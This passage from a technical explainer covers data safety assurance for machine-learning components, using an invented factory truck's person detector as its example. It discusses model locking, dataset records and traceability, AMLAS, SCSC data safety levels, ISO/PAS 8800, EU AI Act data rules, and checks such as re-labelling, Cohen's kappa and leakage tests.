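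The case for locking a model (keeping its weights fixed) is that evidence about it can accumulate. A year without injuries across the fleet supports a claim of less than one injury in about 67,000 hours. If the developers replace the detector every month, each version runs for only about 16,700 hours, which supports a claim of less than one in about 5,600. Experience with earlier versions is still informative, but the developers have to argue that it applies to the new version, and the eight new misses in the comparison show how that argument can fail.

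The case for locking is therefore strongest when conditions are stable and the worst failures are so rare that only long service would reveal them. Locking is also better when a team's test sets are too small to detect a regression in the subgroups that matter. The case for retraining is stronger when a fault is known and serious, and the team can test each dangerous subgroup properly and quickly restore the old version.

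The case for locking a model is weaker when its environment changes, because the evidence for it then goes out of date even if the model stays the same. Keeping the original detector unchanged did not make it any safer in the cold store. The factory could respond without retraining, by keeping the old detector and setting a walking-pace limit in the cold store. This would leave the evidence for the main hall intact and give the developers time to test a new version. It will often be the best first step, even when they intend to retrain.

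Some developers cannot lock the whole model because they do not control it. A medical product may use a large general-purpose model from another company, and that company can change the model after the product goes on sale. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper raises the possibility that manufacturers would need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own. The paper sets no policy, so the August 2025 guidance still applies.

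## How the analysis is recorded and checked

Anyone judging whether the evidence for an old detector still holds has to know what data went into it and why the developers chose them. An outside reviewer needs the same information before the factory first approves the truck, and cannot rely on the developers' memories. Good records let the reviewer check the analysis, but records can be complete even when the dataset is poor, so the reviewer has to look at the data as well.

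### The records a reviewer needs

Published methods give the records different names, but a reviewer of the truck would want at least these.

| Record | What it must show | Example for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Data requirements | What the data must contain, and the reason for each number | 300 crouching people in the test data, because finding all of them supports a miss rate below 1% |
| Hazard-to-data trace | Which hazard each requirement addresses | Crouching people → missed detection → truck drives on |
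| Provenance | Who collected each batch, where, when and with what equipment | The camera and bracket in use on each day of filming |
| Labelling | The annotators' instructions and training, and how the team settled disagreements | A box begins when a head or limb appears |
| Dataset versions | Exactly which files trained and tested which model | A checksum for each version, a short code that changes if any file changes |
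| Validation results | The outcome of every check, including failures | 14 late boxes in the first 200 sequences |
| Known gaps and accepted risks | What is missing, what protects people meanwhile, and who accepted the risk | Nobody filmed people lying on the floor |

Recording the reason for each requirement matters as much as recording the requirement. If "2,000 night images" is recorded without a reason, nobody can tell whether 2,000 is still enough after the factory sends the truck into a second hall. Records of failed checks are useful too. If a dataset passed its label check on the fourth attempt, the errors found in the first three suggest what kinds of error may remain.

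A developer can find a gap, but somebody responsible for the truck's use has to decide whether to run the truck anyway. The record should therefore name that person and give a date for reviewing the decision.

### One trace from hazard to evidence

Here is how the records might fit together for one defect from the truck's data FMEA. The details are invented.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The truck keeps moving towards a person it has not detected |
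| Vehicle requirement | The truck stops before it reaches anybody in its path |
| Detector requirement | The detector misses fewer than 1% of crouching people, at 95% confidence |
| Data defect | The crew filmed in the aisles, where few people crouch |
| Data requirement | At least 300 crouching people in the test data, each a different person |
| Provenance | 312 workers at three sites, filmed on nine days in September |
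| Dataset version | Test set 2.3, with its checksum |
| Data validation | A second annotator confirmed all 312; none of them appears in the training data |
| Test result | Detector 1.4 missed none of the 312, so its miss rate is probably below 0.96% |
| Known gap | The crew filmed only six of the 312 under night lighting |
| Accepted risk | Walking pace on the night shift until the crew films more; signed by the factory's safety manager |

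Reviewers can follow the links in both directions, as in the data FMEA, so they can also start from the hazards and look for any that no data requirement addresses.

The gap near the bottom is easy to overlook because the data meet the requirement as written. But the data include only six crouching people at night, so even with no misses, the miss rate for that group could be as high as 39%. The team should impose the speed limit and also add night lighting to the requirement. Otherwise the next crew may meet the requirement again by recording another 300 people in daylight.

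### The data stage of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building a safety case alongside an ML component. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) divide it into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. They designed it mainly for models trained on labelled examples before they enter service, not for large language models.

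The data stage has four activities:

1. Define the data requirements, and write a justification report that explains why data meeting them would be good enough to develop a safe model.
2. Generate the data, and keep a log of how the team collected, processed and augmented them (added altered or synthetic examples), with the problems and decisions along the way.
3. Validate the data against the requirements, consider how they differ from the real environment, and record the results.
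4. Use these records to complete a template argument.

The requirements fall under four headings. Relevance is how well the data represent the place where the model will work and the equipment it will work with, so images from another factory's camera need a justification. Completeness is whether the data cover the conditions that the model must withstand, such as darkness or dust. Accuracy concerns the errors and variation that collection, processing and labelling introduce. Balance is whether each class has enough examples. Paterson and colleagues describe equal numbers as the ideal but accept that dangerous cases are often hard to collect, so the practical test is whether the data include enough of these cases to meet the safety requirements.

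The argument is a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard notation in which a claim branches into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. The top claim is that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient. It branches into two claims. The first is that the requirements are good enough, which is supported by the justification report. The second is that the data satisfy the requirements, which is supported by separate validation results for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.

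The most useful feature of this argument is that it keeps its branches separate. The June film of the factory could pass the second branch, with every planned image present and every box in the right place, but it would fail the first because the requirements left out the night shift.

AMLAS treats verification data differently from development data. People outside the development team should collect the verification data and deliberately include difficult but realistic cases, so the data need not be balanced or complete. As a result, the overall score on these data does not estimate performance in use until the team reweights it by how often each kind of case occurs in use.

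### The traffic-sign example

Hawkins uses much the same argument to show how a developer could meet ISO/PAS 8800. The document calls for a planned dataset lifecycle, evidence from each phase and from the dataset safety analyses, and a specification of the dataset requirements. Developers must also be able to trace those requirements to the AI system's safety requirements.

In the example, a car has to recognise stop signs in 95% of the camera frames taken within 80 metres of them. Hawkins turns this and two other safety requirements, on false detections and location, into a minimum score for the detector. The detector must also reach this score in rain, fog and other difficult conditions. Five data requirements follow. The last column below lists questions that a reviewer might still ask.

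| Data requirement | Evidence in the example | Remaining question |
|---|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's own camera | A different camera, with comparable performance and the same resolution | Was it at the same height and angle? |
| Only signs found on UK roads | Images from Germany, with irrelevant signs removed | Do the signs stand where a British car will meet them? |
| Each box contains the whole sign | Training for annotators and a random sample of boxes | How large was the sample, and how many errors did it contain? |
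| Equal numbers of every sign | Rare wildlife signs merged into one class; surplus speed-limit signs left out | Do the data meet the requirement, or did the team change it? |
| Every viable combination of conditions | A count by condition, then synthetic images to make up for too little heavy rain | How many combinations are still missing? |

The example is meant to show how the records fit together, so it leaves questions open, some of them important. Hawkins notes that representative images should reflect the camera's mounting position, but the evidence covers only the camera's performance and resolution. Germans drive on the right and the British on the left, so roadside signs tend to appear on opposite sides of the image. Deleting the signs that Britain doesn't use does not remove this difference.

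The count by condition is also a much weaker check than the requirement it supports. No condition has more than four levels, so four well-chosen images could show every level of every condition and still cover only four of the 1,728 combinations. Software testers often compromise by covering every pair of levels from different conditions, such as heavy rain with darkness. This list has 183 such pairs, including any that cannot occur, and a team could realistically check them all.

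Merging the wildlife signs seems reasonable, because confusing two kinds of animal warning will not make a car run through a junction. But the original requirement was for equal numbers of each sign, and the data no longer meet it. The team should amend the requirement and record why, so that a later team building a wildlife-warning feature does not assume that the classes are separate.

### Six principles and fifty objectives

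AMLAS covers the data behind a model, but the truck also depends on its aisle map and speed settings. The Safety-Critical Systems Club covers all of these with six principles. In short, teams must:

1. define data safety requirements that address how data contribute to hazards;
2. preserve the intent of those requirements as engineers break them down into more detailed ones;
3. satisfy them, with evidence;
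4. identify and mitigate hazards that come from how the system uses its data;
5. match the confidence in the evidence to the data's contribution to risk;
6. maintain all of this through every change and reuse.

There are 50 objectives, with their outputs, under the principles. To claim conformance, a team must provide evidence for the 47 that use "SHALL". The other three use "SHOULD", and a team may depart from them if it understands, documents and approves the consequences.

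Many outputs match the records in the first table, including a list of risks linked to data and their properties, traceability reports and verification reports. Outputs that are less common elsewhere include a report on how well the system could cope with missing or hidden data, and one on unintended behaviour, including behaviour that malicious data might cause. Teams must also justify the tools they use to analyse data. For example, if a script counts crouching people in the truck's images, the team must show that it counts correctly.

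The guidance also covers the wildlife signs. Teams must identify any data safety requirement that they meet only partly or not at all, and justify the shortfall. This removes some of the pressure to reword a requirement until the data pass.

Fifty objectives would be a lot of paperwork for a small developer. The club allows developers to adapt the process, and the methods suggested in its second volume are optional. The amount of effort depends mainly on the data safety assurance level.

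### Data safety assurance levels

A data safety assurance level (DSAL) runs from 0 to 4 and sets how rigorous the evidence about a data risk must be. It is not a probability of failure. In the February 2025 edition of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) guidance, the usual method for assigning a DSAL combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood before the risk is treated.

| Severity | High likelihood | Medium likelihood | Low likelihood |
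|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Significant | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Major | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Catastrophic | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Suppose the truck's team rates the severity of a collision with a crouching worker as major and its likelihood as medium, which gives a risk level of 3. The team then consults tables of methods that the guidance recommends for that level and for the data property at risk. It may choose other methods, since the tables are not exhaustive. The team may accept a level 0 risk if reducing it further would cost too much. Accepting a higher-level risk is likely to need a justification.

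A separate rating of the organisation's overall data risk on a project affects how formal the records are. A brief memo about a risk decision may be enough on a low-risk project, while a high-risk project may need a detailed record under formal control, for example in the hazard log. Version 4.0 keeps the assurance levels and requires teams to justify them and carry them through each level of the design.

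SCSC also wants teams to compare the data's level with that of the surrounding software, because either can undermine the other. Old software with little error checking may fail dangerously when it receives a bad value. Software can also make good data late, for example by holding a map update in a queue for an hour.

The likelihood rating is the weak point. If the June film shows almost nobody crouching, the team may conclude that crouching is rare and rate the likelihood as low. That would reduce the level from 3 to 2, so the shortage of crouching images would itself lead to less scrutiny of that shortage. The team can avoid this by asking the people who work at the machines how common crouching is, instead of counting images.

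### What is binding and what is voluntary

AMLAS, the Data Safety Guidance and ISO/PAS 8800 are voluntary unless a contract requires them, but a company that claims to follow one must be able to support the claim. The law mostly regulates the finished product. As of December 2026, the European Union has adopted specific rules on training data for high-risk AI, but they do not apply yet.

| Product | Rules on AI data | Voluntary documents |
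|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk AI in the EU, such as some systems for critical infrastructure | Article 10 of the AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Standards still in preparation |
| Medical devices in the EU | Article 10, from 2 August 2028, for high-risk AI | ISO/TS 24971-2 |
| Factory vehicles in the EU | Equivalent requirements under machinery law, by 2 August 2028 | AI standards for machinery not yet available |
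| Aircraft in the EU | EASA's proposal, not yet adopted | SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324, still a draft |
| Cars in the EU | To come through vehicle law | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Medical devices in the US | General device law | FDA guidance, including on planned changes |

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must address matters such as the origin of the data, labelling, possible bias, and gaps that could prevent compliance. A data impact analysis would supply much of the evidence that these requirements are met. Unlike the analysis, Article 10 is also meant to prevent discrimination, but it does not cover operational data such as the truck's map, which the analysis includes.

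The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the supporting standards were late. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that most of those rules would otherwise have started to apply on 2 August 2026. The regulation also moved the provisions on using sensitive personal data to detect bias out of Article 10, but did not change that article's main quality criteria.

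In general, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A manufacturer with an older model has a reason to keep records before the law requires them, because a later redesign could bring the whole system under Article 10.

The European Commission may limit AI Act requirements for medical devices where medical-device law already covers them equally well. ISO/TS 24971-2, ISO's guidance on machine learning in medical devices, explains how to apply the risk-management standard ISO 14971 to risks such as poor data management and unwanted bias. It does not change that standard's requirements.

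Different rules apply to the factory truck because the 2026 regulation moved machinery to a list of products to which Article 10 does not apply directly. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped, since the Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements will cover AI that counts as high-risk because it is a safety component or is itself the machine. A detector that triggers an emergency brake is clearly a safety component, but its classification also depends on whether an outside body has to assess the product. According to EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, no harmonised AI standards exist yet under the machinery regulation, but the regulation's essential health and safety requirements apply in full.

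Aviation law has a similar arrangement. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 10. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the agency had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal is meant to adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Until the EU adopts such rules, applicants for aircraft certification have no binding EASA specification for training data.

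The industry standard is not finished either. SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, are writing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. Committee slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE has listed 31 December 2026. There is no sign of a final version as of early December 2026, so an applicant who cites the standard now is citing a draft that may still change.

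### Checking the data and the argument

A law or standard can require records, but someone must still check whether they are accurate. Five kinds of check are common, and each misses some kinds of error.

| Check | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review of the records | Missing reasons, broken traces, gaps that nobody accepted | Events that differed from the written account |
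| Re-labelling a sample | Careless or inconsistent labels | Mistakes in the labelling instructions; missing kinds of case |
| Leakage and coverage tests | Shared images; empty categories | Conditions that nobody listed |
| Reproducing the dataset | Lost files, undocumented edits, wrong versions | Faults that the process repeats faithfully |
| Challenging the argument | Evidence that does not support the claim | False evidence that looks convincing |

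An independent reviewer should look at some of the data as well as read about them. Fifty random images from the June film, for example, would show daylight in every window, whatever lighting the collection plan specified. An independent reviewer may still share the developers' assumptions if they had the same training, and may be reluctant to press an awkward point if the developers are paying them.

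The choice of sample for re-labelling determines which errors can be found. If the reviewer checks 300 existing boxes and finds no errors, the error rate among boxes is probably below 1%. But checking existing boxes can't find people who were never given one. To find them, the second annotator has to start from unlabelled images.

High agreement between annotators can also mislead. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images contain a crouching person. Two annotators each find ten of them, but only five are the same. They agree on 990 images, or 99%, because most images contain nobody crouching. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

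kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two annotators agree on 99% of images, and each reports a crouching person in 1% of them. Two people guessing at that rate would agree on 0.01² + 0.99² = 98.02% of images. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore (0.99 − 0.9802) ÷ 0.0198 ≈ 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is a much better warning of inconsistent labels than the 99% raw agreement. Even so, if both annotators follow instructions to ignore anybody whose legs are hidden, they can reach a kappa of 1 while missing the same crouching people.

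Leakage tests usually start with exact copies, which a computer can find by comparing checksums. Finding near copies requires comparing the images themselves. With 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images, there are 20 million pairs, which is manageable. This comparison can still miss a worker who appears in both sets in different jackets, so the team should also compare the two sets' lists of people, places and recording days. If the developers started from a network trained by someone else on public images, they may be unable to rule out that its training data included a public test set.

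To reproduce a dataset, someone outside the team rebuilds it from the raw recordings, using the stored scripts and instructions, and compares checksums. If the rebuilt set has 9,870 images and the original had 10,000, somebody must explain the missing 130. Synthetic images are harder to reproduce. Hawkins's example uses generative AI to add rain and glare, and the same request may produce different images next year. Storing the images is safer than relying on generating them again.

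Privacy law can make it impossible to reproduce an analysis exactly. A developer of skin-lesion software may need to know patients' ethnic origin to test whether the software works equally well for everyone. The European Union's 2026 regulation allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data under strict conditions, including that they delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. After that, a reviewer cannot rerun the subgroup test. The developer should therefore have an independent person check the results before the data is deleted, and keep the method and the overall figures.

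Challenging the argument means asking, for each step, how the evidence could be true and the claim false. The traffic-sign example has a good candidate. The safety requirement is to detect stop signs in 95% of frames, and the requirement for the detector is a mean average precision of at least 0.90. For one type of sign, this score is roughly the area under a graph of precision (the share of detections that are correct) against recall (the share of signs detected). A detector that finds 90% of the signs, raises no false alarms and never finds the other 10% scores

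1.0 × 0.90 + 0 × 0.10 = 0.90

It passes, yet it misses signs in 10% of frames, twice what the safety requirement allows. Paterson and colleagues say that developers must justify the threshold against all three safety requirements. But the calculation they suggest deals with the sign's location, so a reviewer should ask for a separate limit on missed signs.

Hawkins wants to show that the detector is at least as good as a competent human driver in fog. The fog tests find how much artificial haze the detector can tolerate before its score falls below 0.90. The limit is 0.5 on the test's own scale. This is useful evidence about the detector, but to support the claim about drivers, the team would also have to measure human drivers and work out what 0.5 means on a real road.

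The wording of requirements deserves the same attention. Paterson and colleagues require the probability of falsely detecting a stop sign to be below 1% in each frame. Hawkins writes that the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". The intention is presumably the same, but an engineer could read the second version as allowing false detections up to 99% of the time. A test team that took it literally could approve a very dangerous detector and record that it met the requirement.

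### Whether the records reflect practice

Interviews by Heyn and colleagues with practitioners from five companies give some reason to doubt that tidy records describe what teams really do. The researchers sorted 17 challenges into six groups. One group concerns missing guidelines for selecting data, including unclear criteria for when a dataset is complete, and another concerns safety standards that do not suit machine learning. A team that doesn't know what "complete" means can still fill in a completeness report, and a reviewer who has only the report may not notice that the team lacked clear criteria.

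The interviews took place before ISO published its document on AI in road vehicles, so practice may have improved since. No newer interview study or audit appears to have compared the data safety records of a product in service with the data. Penquitt and colleagues came closest to an audit when they relabelled public image datasets that researchers had relied on for years and found many unlabelled objects. But those are research datasets, and a company that has to defend a safety case may take more care.

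Even specialists can write a record that describes the wrong thing. In the traffic-sign example, Paterson and colleagues support the requirement about boxes around signs with a statement that annotators learned to label partly hidden vehicles. Hawkins's version of the sentence says "signs" instead. The slip is harmless in a teaching example, but in a real safety case it would suggest that somebody had copied the text from another project. The reviewer should then ask to see the instructions that the annotators actually used.

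A reviewer can test whether the team uses its records daily by picking an image at random and asking the team to show, from the records, who filmed it, who labelled it and which requirement it helps to meet. If this takes a few minutes, the records are probably in daily use, but if it takes a week, the team may have assembled them for the review.

The dates of the requirements also matter, because requirements that the team wrote before filming can show what the crew failed to collect. If the team wrote them afterwards, they may only describe what the crew happened to film, and the data will meet all of them. The truck's reviewer could therefore ask for an example of the analysis changing the collection plan, such as an extra week of filming on the night shift, and check it against the timestamps on the images.
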